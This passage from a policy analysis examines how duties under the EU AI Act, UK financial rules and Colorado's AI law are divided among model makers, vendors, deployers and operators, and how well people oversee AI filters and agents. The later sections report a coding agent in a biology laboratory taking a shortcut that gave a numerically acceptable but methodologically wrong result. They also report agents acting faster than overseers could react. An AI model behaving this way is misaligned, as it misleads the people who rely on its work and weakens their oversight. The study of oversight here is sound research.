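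Schnurr counts source code, model weights and internal documents among the things a supplier may need to protect. Suppliers may also see performance figures as sensitive because a competitor could use them, and details of security weaknesses could help an attacker. He warns that if suppliers find the duties too uncertain or too heavy, they may stop selling to makers of high-risk products, and patients or applicants would lose whatever benefit those products offered.

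Many of suppliers' concerns about trade secrets are reasonable. The Act requires companies to respect trade secrets while they share information, but it doesn't say that calling something a secret ends the duty to share it. A confidentiality agreement can often protect the supplier and still give the customer what it needs, as can an auditor who sees the evidence and reports the result.

Developers also have a weak case for treating error rates as trade secrets. Any customer with a thousand scans and a few days can measure how often the model misreads dates. EU trade-secret law protects only information that people in the field don't generally know and can't readily obtain. The developer's complete test set might meet that definition, but an error rate that any customer can measure probably doesn't.

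The objection is stronger when the intermediary is also a rival. A cloud company may rent out the model company's product while selling a model of its own. If test results have to pass through the cloud company, the model company has good reason to hold them back. Schnurr's preferred chain makes this problem worse, and the simplest remedy is to let the model company send sensitive information straight to the vendor.

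### Suppliers that forbid high-risk use

A supplier can avoid the duties in Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) contains no such exemption, but Schnurr would in effect create one by letting suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms of service or contracts. He argues that a company shouldn't have to meet requirements designed for hiring or medicine just because a customer used its product in one of those fields. Otherwise, the rules for high-risk systems could spread through the whole market for digital services.

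When a supplier bans the use of its product for hiring and means it, vendors can infer that nobody has prepared the product for that use and that they should look elsewhere. This divides duties fairly, because the supplier avoids the work of preparing the product for hiring but also gives up the sales.

A supplier can ban a use in one sentence and then not enforce the ban. Suppose hiring vendors bring a supplier €300,000 a year, and answering their questions would cost €100,000. The supplier earns €200,000 from them if it answers the questions and nothing if it enforces a ban on hiring uses. If it writes the ban but doesn't enforce it, it keeps €300,000. A supplier that cared only about profit would choose the unenforced ban unless it expected to pay more than €100,000 in penalties for it.

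Schnurr anticipates this and proposes that a ban wouldn't protect a supplier that already had a contract concerning the high-risk system if its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and had accepted it. For example, a company couldn't rely on terms that forbid using its model for hiring while advertising the model to recruiters. This limit is sensible but depends on what the supplier knew, so it again rewards a company for not checking how customers use its model. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers could often tell that a customer is sending it thousands of CVs. It would be safer to let a ban protect only suppliers that make reasonable efforts to enforce it, for example by asking large customers what they are building and closing accounts that break the rule.

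Article 53 has no matching exemption, so the maker of a general-purpose model can't avoid its documentation duties by forbidding the model's use in hiring. But a vendor that ignores the ban has weak grounds for demanding the maker's help with its hiring product.

### The UK's route through regulated customers

The UK has no general equivalent of Article 25. Teichmann describes the country's approach to AI as "pro-innovation" and context-driven, and it relies heavily on regulators that already supervise particular industries. In finance, those regulators mostly put pressure on the customer, who then has to get the information from the supplier.

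A bank might use the same model to read dates on loan applicants' payslips. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, sets outsourcing rules in the SYSC 8 chapter of its handbook. Under these rules, a firm that hands a critical or important function to a supplier remains fully responsible for it and must keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier. The firm must also make sure that the supplier reports developments that could seriously affect the supplier's performance, and that the firm, its auditors and the regulator can access the relevant data and premises.

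The FCA's rules bind the bank, but they also give suppliers a reason to grant test access. A model company can refuse a supermarket this access and probably still make the sale. If it refuses a bank that can't lawfully sign without access, it loses that sale, and it will lose the next bank's too. The rules in effect make many customers ask for the same thing, which each might be unable to get alone.

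These rules have limited reach, though. Reading payslips may not count as a critical or important function, especially if staff check every loan. The rules also don't mention error rates or failure modes, so a bank with excellent audit rights could still never learn about the dates if it doesn't know what to ask.

The critical third parties regime covers suppliers that are too important for each bank to supervise separately. Since January 2025, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA have had rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must test its ability to cope with disruption, report serious incidents, and give its financial customers enough information to manage their risks from its important services. The regulators can also demand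 information from the supplier directly, but banks keep their own responsibilities.

This regime comes closer to the EU's approach because it puts duties on the supplier, but it exists to stop many banks failing at once. A model company might qualify because half the banking system would stop working without it, and regulators would then want to know how quickly it could restore service. They may never notice a model that runs without interruption but misreads 3 per cent of dates.

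| | EU AI Act | UK outsourcing rules | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the legal duty | Supplier, and the provider that signs the agreement | Financial firm | Designated supplier |
| What triggers it | A general-purpose model or a high-risk use | A critical or important function | Danger to the financial system |
| Facts it is best at obtaining | Limits of a model or component | Quality and continuity of a service | Resilience to major disruption |
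| Main gap | Article 25 doesn't apply yet | Other industries | Ordinary errors |

A British supermarket gets little from either set of financial rules. It can negotiate its contract, and UK data protection law requires a vendor that processes applicants' data on its behalf to allow audits and provide the information needed to show that the vendor meets its data protection duties. The supermarket should then be able to learn who can see the CVs and where the vendor stores them, but probably not how often the model gets a date wrong.

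## Setting the deployer's duties

Suppose the supermarket chain gets good answers from its vendor. It learns which CVs the vendor tested the filter on (typed ones from office applicants), how often the filter hid qualified people, and which faults the vendor knows about. It still doesn't know whether the filter will work for warehouse applicants who photograph their paper CVs. Only the chain knows, or can easily find out, who applies, what they send, how fast its recruiters work and what happens to people the filter hides.

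The chain uses both this local knowledge and facts from its suppliers to carry out its duties. The table lists these duties in the order the chain should perform them.

| Duty | Upstream fact it depends on | If that fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the planned use with the tested use | Intended use, test population, untested conditions | Treat every condition as untested |
| Test on its own cases | Exact version, error rate, how the vendor counted errors | Test anyway, using managers' past decisions as the benchmark |
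| Set limits | Known failures and what triggers them | Allow only the kinds of case that passed the chain's own test |
| Choose and train operators | What an error looks like on the screen | Show operators the original document beside every score |
| Keep logs | What the product records, and for how long | Save inputs, scores and settings itself, or don't buy |
| Suspend use | Signs of failure and the level at which to act | Set a level from the chain's own test results |

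The comparison can fit on one page. The vendor tested the tool on office jobs and typed CVs with a cut-off of 50, whereas the chain plans to use it for warehouse jobs, with some photographed CVs and a cut-off of 60. The chain should either test each of these differences or exclude it from use.

To test the filter, the chain could run it on 400 past applications that its managers had judged suitable, half typed and half photographed, without letting the results affect anyone's application. Suppose the filter would have hidden 8 of the 200 typed CVs (4 per cent) and 30 of the 200 photographed ones (15 per cent). The chain would then have grounds to limit the filter's use, for example to typed CVs only. But if managers used to reject older applicants unfairly, those people would be missing from the 400, so somebody should also reread a sample of past rejections.

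Before it starts using the filter, the chain should decide what would make it stop. It might suspend the filter if a monthly check of 100 suitable typed applications finds that the filter hid more than 10. If the filter's true rate of hiding such applications were still 4 per cent, that result would occur by chance less than once in 400 months.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. The table, based on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, separates the duties that depend on the provider's instructions from those that depend on what the deployer knows.

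| Duty | Provider's instructions | Deployer's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system as instructed (26(1)) | Yes | Little |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need (26(2)) | Which oversight measures to use | Which staff are suitable |
| Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative (26(4)) | Intended purpose | What people actually send |
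| Monitor the system (26(5)) | Yes | Little |
| Suspend use and report if even correct use may present a risk (26(5)) | Little | Yes |
| Keep logs under its control for at least six months (26(6)) | What the system records | Whether it needs them for longer |
| Tell workers and the people it makes decisions about (26(7) and 26(11)) | Little | Yes |

The provider is supposed to design the system and explain how to use it safely, while the deployer follows those instructions and reports what the provider can't see. This division makes sense if the instructions are good. But the deployer has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if those instructions list no signs of failure, the duty to monitor requires little of the deployer.

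Article 26 also does not explicitly require deployers to test the system on their own cases. The closest duty concerns input data. The chain controls how applicants send their CVs, so it arguably has to check whether phone photographs suit a filter intended for typed documents, and it can hardly do that without running some through the filter.

The duty to suspend use has a related weakness. It applies when the deployer has "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, and a chain that never checks hidden applications will seldom have such a reason. A deployer that followed every instruction and checked nothing else would probably comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties start on the same dates as the information-sharing duties in Article 25, which for hiring means December 2, 2027.

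### The impact assessment in Article 27

Some deployers must also assess how their use of a system could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things the assessment must describe: how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer knows most of this from its own setting, but it must take the provider's information into account when describing the risks of harm and follow the provider's instructions for oversight.

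The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital using the filter to hire porters would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket using it on far more applicants would not. What the employers know can't explain this difference, since both know their applicants equally well. The European Commission's *Recital 96* instead points to the public nature of services such as education, healthcare and housing. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities can require more.

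A deployer must do the assessment before first using the system, update it when something changes, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The deployer can rely on earlier assessments "in similar cases", including the provider's. The July 2026 amendment, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment.

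None of the six items in the fundamental rights impact assessment requires a measured error rate, so a deployer could complete it without running any tests. Its questionnaire may become more demanding. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft until January 15, 2027. Deployers must comply from December 2, 2027.

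### When a deployer takes on the maker's duties

A deployer that changes a system may become its provider in law. It then has to manage the system's risks, write the technical documents and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's text of Article 25(1) gives three triggers:

- **Rebranding.** The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
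- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system substantially, and the system remains high-risk.
- **New purpose.** It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee or plan it, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that bought a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The paper belongs to the same industry-supported CERRE series as Schnurr's work on information sharing. The last column of the table adds who would have the new knowledge.

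| Change | Substantial modification? | Who has the new knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer also ranks staff for promotion, using attendance data and a new video feature | Probably, if nobody planned for it | Retailer |
| Retailer uses the system for every job it advertises | Unclear | Retailer |
| Retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear | Retailer, if it tests the result |
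| Retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off on the vendor's settings page | Unclear | Retailer |
| Vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on what the original assessment covered | Vendor and model company |

Who is responsible for a changed cut-off depends largely on how broad the vendor's original assessment was. If it covered cut-offs from 30 to 70, the supermarket's move from 50 to 60 is a planned change and the vendor remains responsible for it. That is a good result if the vendor tested the whole range. If the vendor listed the range without testing it, neither company knows how a cut-off of 60 affects older applicants.

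The new-purpose trigger applies most clearly when a company deliberately turns a general assistant into a hiring tool. Schnurr also describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which some HR staff then use to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether this use makes the company a provider, and its managers may not know about it. An employer should tell staff which uses it allows and check from time to time how they use the assistant. The assistant's maker can't necessarily avoid responsibility by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, such an exclusion is insufficient if the maker's marketing promotes those uses.

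### Whether the triggers follow knowledge

The new-purpose trigger is well suited to placing duties on the party that knows about the new use. A company that starts using an assistant to rank applicants knows it is doing so, but the assistant's maker often doesn't. The company, as the new provider, still lacks the maker's knowledge of the original system, so the Act normally requires the maker to help.

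Rebranding a system is poor evidence that a company knows how it works. The supermarket could put its own logo on the filter and supply it to franchise shops without learning anything about how the filter works. A better reason for giving duties to the company that rebrands a system is that people hold the company whose name they see responsible. Article 25(1) allows for the mismatch between duties and knowledge by letting the companies allocate the duties differently in a contract.

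The substantial modification trigger usually assigns duties to the party with the relevant knowledge, because whoever makes a change is best placed to know what it was. However, the trigger covers only changes to the system itself, and some important changes are to the conditions in which it is used. When the supermarket invites photographed CVs, it may create an untested condition without changing the filter.

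Schnurr's hospital example shows the same problem in a chain of four AI systems. One vendor recalibrates a tool that scores the risk of surgery, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Two other tools, one advising on anaesthetic doses and one warning of deterioration after surgery, use that score and may now receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. No vendor has substantially modified its own product, but the hospital's combined system has changed. The hospital connected the tools, so it is probably the only party that knows they all need to be tested together.

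Small changes can also add up. If 4 per cent of qualified applicants are hidden and each update adds one percentage point, the share would reach 10 per cent after six updates, although no single update looks important. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of such a series, but warns that they would create extra work for companies.

He also finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. The vendor might spend weeks investigating complaints about its filter without knowing that the supermarket had retrained it.

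The triggers are also all-or-nothing, in that a deployer takes on all of the provider's duties if it meets one and none if it falls just short. A supermarket might therefore leave out a useful check on blurred photographs for fear of becoming a provider. A rule based more closely on what each party can know would require whoever makes a change to test what it affects and report the result to the others, whether or not the party making the change becomes the provider. EU product guidance already contains part of this idea, as Schnurr notes that after a substantial modification a company needn't repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

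### The one-third-of-compute guideline

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains a separate threshold for companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under Commission guidelines, such a company becomes a provider of the model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Under Article 53, a company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its modification. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the guidelines aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement.

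Almost no deployer will reach that threshold. Suppose a developer trained its model on 15 trillion words, and the supermarket fine-tunes it on 100,000 past CVs of 500 words each. If each word takes the same computing power in both cases, the supermarket would reach the threshold at

15 trillion ÷ 3 = 5 trillion words

but it has used only

100,000 × 500 = 50 million words

or one hundred-thousandth of that amount. Yet if managers used to favour younger applicants, those 50 million words could teach the model to do the same. The supermarket is the only party that knows which CVs it used and how its managers judged them.

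Computing power is easy to measure and may be a fair guide to whether a model has gained new general abilities, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model has become unfair to warehouse applicants. The high-risk rules could still apply, because fine-tuning a hiring filter's model might count as a substantial modification of the filter.

Orrick finds that when a modification falls below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must update the model's documents. This implies that the original developer remains responsible, even though the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell it anything. The guidelines also don't settle whether several small modifications count together. Orrick advises developers to use their contracts to require reports of fine-tuning. That would help, but the supermarket should still keep its own record, since it will need one to explain the filter's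 results.

### Colorado's abandoned assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer than the EU's to requiring every deployer to investigate. It paired documentation from developers with assessments by deployers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that both had a duty of reasonable care and that the law required annual impact assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that deployers had to manage risks, review their systems every year and publish summaries.

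No deployer ever had to comply with Colorado's original AI law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state first moved the starting date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, and that the law drew significant industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. On May 14, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

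The new law keeps the developer's duties and drops most of the deployer's. According to the Chinese-language news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and how to use the system properly. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, but no longer have to assess it first. If the system contributes to an unfavourable decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the decision and tell the person how to correct wrong data or request a human review.

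This gives deployers information without requiring them to add any of their own. Explanations to individuals are valuable. A rejected applicant, for example, may spot a misread date at once. But applicants who see only their own results can't tell that the filter hides older applicants six times as often as younger ones. Someone has to compare results across age groups to find that, and the replacement law drops the annual assessment that might have made the deployer do it.

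Its liability rules more closely follow what each party can know. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that courts will divide liability by each company's share of fault, and that developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract.

In December 2026 neither law is in force. SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules, and complained that the state hadn't estimated the cost of compliance. Enforcement could start even later. LawFuel reported in June that the court's stay also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on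 a request by the AI company xAI to block enforcement. xAI will file that request only after the state finishes its rules.

### How many deployers test

The best figures come from American hospitals, which use predictive models for tasks such as identifying patients whose condition may worsen. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) found that 65 per cent of hospitals used such models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had checked for bias. The study used 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota.

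*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives newer figures from the same survey series. Its percentages are for hospitals that use predictive AI.

| What hospitals evaluated | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
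| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Nong's lower figures are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most models", so the two analyses probably differ in whether they count hospitals that tested only a few models. The analyses share the 2023 data and an author, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, the 2024 results suggest that hospitals were testing more of their models than in 2023.

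The survey figures don't measure how good the tests were, since a check of twenty records might count the same as a study of twenty thousand. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and only 51 per cent responded in 2024. Respondents were typically chief information officers, yet 15 per cent didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated accuracy, and 21 per cent didn't know whether it had evaluated bias. Three-quarters of hospitals reported that several people or groups were accountable for evaluation, which may bring in more expertise or lead each group to assume that another did the work.

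Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Yet 79 per cent of hospitals with models got some from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Hospitals that only bought models knew the least about them, so they had the most to learn from a local test, but they were less likely to run one.

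No comparable survey covers employers. Small firms preparing for the EU's rules often treat oversight as the supplier's job, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which is based on one adviser's work with deployers. If a fair number of hospitals don't test most of their models, supermarkets probably don't test most of theirs either.

### Small deployers and shared testing

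One objection is that a small deployer can't do all this. It may have no analyst and no spare money, and it also has too few cases, which it can't fix by working harder. Suppose a small employer gets 40 suitable applicants a year. Even if the filter hides none of them, its true error rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

Lawmakers have answered the objection differently. California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on January 1, 2027, exclude businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, while Colorado's new law applies to organisations of any size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An exemption saves small firms work but leaves their applicants less protected.

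Shared testing is a better reply. If 25 such employers pool their results, they have 1,000 suitable applicants, and finding no errors would rule out an error rate much above 0.3 per cent. They can send counts to a trade association without sharing the CVs. The vendor could pay for the testing, but its customers should choose the cases, because the vendor has a reason to prefer easy ones. Nong and colleagues similarly recommend technical support and evaluation tools for hospitals, and Article 27 already lets deployers reuse each other's impact assessments in similar cases.

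A shared test measures how the filter performs for the average employer, but a small firm may differ from the average. The firm can check this with little effort by running 40 of its own suitable applications through the filter. Suppose the shared test found that the filter hides 5 per cent of suitable applicants, and the firm decides to stop using it if it hides six or more of the 40. If the firm's true rate is also 5 per cent, it would stop by mistake in only about one in 70 checks. If its true rate were 20 per cent, it would detect the problem about five times in six. At 10 per cent, it would do so only about one time in five, so the check is useful mainly for detecting large differences from the average.

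Some small deployers will have nobody to share with, because their use is unusual or the vendor has few customers. They should limit the system to cases they can check, or go without it. Going without it may add very little work for a small employer, since a manager who reads 20 CVs an hour can get through 200 applications a year in ten hours.

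## Setting the duties of the people who run the system

The supermarket chain's tests cover hundreds of applications at once, but its recruiter reviews the day's applications one at a time and can restore a good candidate while an interview slot is still free. She has probably never seen the vendor's test results, though, so she doesn't know which mistakes to expect, and an instruction to "review the AI's output" doesn't give her that information.

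### Four questions about an operator's duty

A manager can turn Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer into four questions about a particular task:

1. Is there a visible sign when the fault occurs?
2. Can this person recognise it?
3. Is there time to check and act before the harm happens?
4. Does this person have the power to act?

An operator should hold a duty only if all four answers are yes. Otherwise the duty moves to whoever can supply what is missing. That party can either fix the problem and hand the duty back to the operator, or do the work itself. The vendor designs the screen, so it can usually supply a sign. The chain controls staffing and authority, so it can supply time and power. Either can teach the recruiter what a sign means.

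| Proposed duty for the recruiter | What is missing | Who takes the duty or fixes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Open the original CV when the screen flags a missing date | Nothing | Recruiter keeps the duty |
| Correct a date that the model has misread as a plausible wrong year | A sign | Vendor shows the scanned date beside the model's reading, or the chain checks a sample |
| Notice that missing dates have become unusually common | Recognition, since she doesn't know the normal rate | Vendor adds an automatic alarm |
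| Read all 200 hidden applications every day | Time | Chain adds staff, or asks for a random sample |
| Stop the filter when it misreads a whole batch | Power | Chain lets her switch it off |

A manager can easily answer yes to all four questions without testing anyone, so the chain should run a trial. It could tell its recruiters that it sometimes plants errors, put 20 test applications with known mistakes into the normal queue, and count how many a recruiter catches. If she catches 8, her true catch rate is probably between 19 and 64 per cent. Even the top of that range is too low for the chain to rely on her alone.

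### What the EU AI Act requires for operators

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, to prepare it for the people who will oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the vendor must enable them to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | Question it helps with |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Sign and recognition |
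| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Recognition |
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognition |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Power |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Power |

The list doesn't mention time. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which arguably implies having enough time. But even if the vendor supplies a clear screen and a working stop button, the chain could give the recruiter 2,000 applications a day. Preventing that depends on the chain's duty to support its overseers.

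A vendor might try to satisfy the item on automation bias with a one-line warning. Requiring the vendor to show how many planted errors typical users catch would be more useful.

The recruiter may never see what the vendor writes about the system's limits, because the vendor addresses its instructions to the deployer, which here is the chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, those instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". The chain has to pick out what its recruiter needs. If the instructions state that accuracy falls with poor scans, for example, she needs to know what a poor scan looks like and what to do with one. According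 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, this article applies to hiring systems from December 2, 2027.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 60 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm

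0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent

In practice, two people looking at the same misleading photograph will often make the same mistake, so the second check probably helps less than this.

A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having a person approve each result. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

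### AI agents in a biology laboratory

AI agents are harder to oversee than a filter because they choose their own steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a study published by the research institute Data & Society, describes what overseeing them is like in practice. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The team writes the tasks, runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines their outputs and logs. Passi and Singh took notes at the team's meetings and interviewed people who build and use agents. They don't count errors, so their cases show how mistakes get past experts but not how often.

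Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and intervention when something goes wrong. A person can't intervene well without the other three, but Passi and Singh found that builders concentrate on intervention, partly because a button that asks the user to approve a step takes less work to build than a clear record of the agent's steps. As a result, operators can intervene but get no sign that they should.

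People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work, and each approach has limits. Auditing afterwards can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to find which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

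Monitoring an agent while it works lets the user intervene earlier, but they have to understand a plan that keeps changing. Steering means setting permissions, budgets and instructions before the agent starts, so the user has to foresee what could go wrong. If the user gives few instructions, the agent may misread the goal, but if they spell out every detail, there is little point in delegating the task.

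In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and checking only the final numbers would not have revealed the fault. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

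Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher could quickly check the analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. An expert can see within seconds if they don't. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The plot would still look plausible. The researcher can reasonably have the duty to look at the plot, but finding a one-frame shift requires an automatic test on data with known labels, which a programmer could write.

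Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps that led to it. Builders should also provide clear controls, with guidance on how to use them, and displays that show only what each user needs. They want deployers to secure access to logs and independent reviews before adopting an agent, and to decide who can stop it, revoke its passwords or demand a rerun. Overseers need time, training and authority, and teams and the wider organisation should also carry out checks.

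These recommendations are sensible, but better displays may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's display to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is a good reason for builders to test displays with planted errors instead of asking users which display they prefer.

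### How much checking fits into an hour

Suppose the chain replaces its filter with an agent that reads applications, looks up past employers, updates records and emails applicants. The agent takes 600 actions an hour, and the recruiter needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking one hour of its work would take

600 × 30 = 18,000 seconds = 5 hours

The agent acts every six seconds, and each check takes 30 seconds. Even if the person overseeing it did nothing else, she could check only 120 of its 600 actions an hour, leaving 480 unchecked. She therefore doesn't have time to fulfil a duty to check every action, however clear her screen is.

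Checking 120 of the 600 actions at random each hour would catch few errors. If six of the 600 are wrong, her sample would contain 1.2 of them on average. If she recognises 40 per cent of the errors she looks at, she would catch about one every two hours, out of the twelve the agent makes in that time. Smaller random checks are still worth doing because, over several weeks, they show the parties in the supply chain how often the agent goes wrong.

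A feasible duty is to approve the actions that are hard to undo. Suppose there are 12 of these an hour, mostly rejection emails, and the vendor makes the agent pause before each one. The recruiter can then spend two minutes on each, which is long enough to open the original CV:

12 × 2 = 24 minutes

She spends 30 minutes of every hour on oversight, including 12 random checks of other actions at 30 seconds each. Two such agents would take up her whole hour, so the parties in the supply chain have to limit how many she runs.

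Other parties must handle the rest of the agent's actions. The vendor can block actions that the job never requires and use software to check every action against simple rules, such as never emailing the same applicant twice. The chain's analyst can examine the log the next day.

This arrangement depends on knowing which actions are hard to undo. A wrong date in a record is easy to correct unless it has already triggered a rejection. The vendor knows what the agent can do and the chain knows what happens next, so they should work together to list the actions that are hard to undo.

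*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise agents during the work. The fruit-fly case supports this, but at 600 actions an hour, people have to choose which actions to supervise. Agents also need to pause before important actions, because *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, includes cases where agents completed such actions faster than anyone could reasonably react.

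### How many errors people catch

Even with enough time, people miss many of AI's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

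Most participants checked the code, but many checked the wrong things. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only general checks like rerunning the example. In another five, their test exposed the defect but they didn't recognise it.

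Participants fixed 28 per cent of defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the chain could try telling recruiters which planted errors they missed. The extra caution that follows an obvious failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, although only six people were in that group. The share fixed also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so no single catch rate will apply to every operator.

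Experts make similar mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, these rates would give the following results for 1,000 outputs:

errors caught: 50 × 0.44 = 22

false alarms: 950 × 0.10 = 95

Fewer than one in five objections would be right, so a manager who saw only the totals might conclude that the reviewer was too suspicious. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI, so an employer should measure what reviewers do as well as what they notice.

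In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. A vendor that adds citations to help operators check its product could therefore make some errors more convincing.

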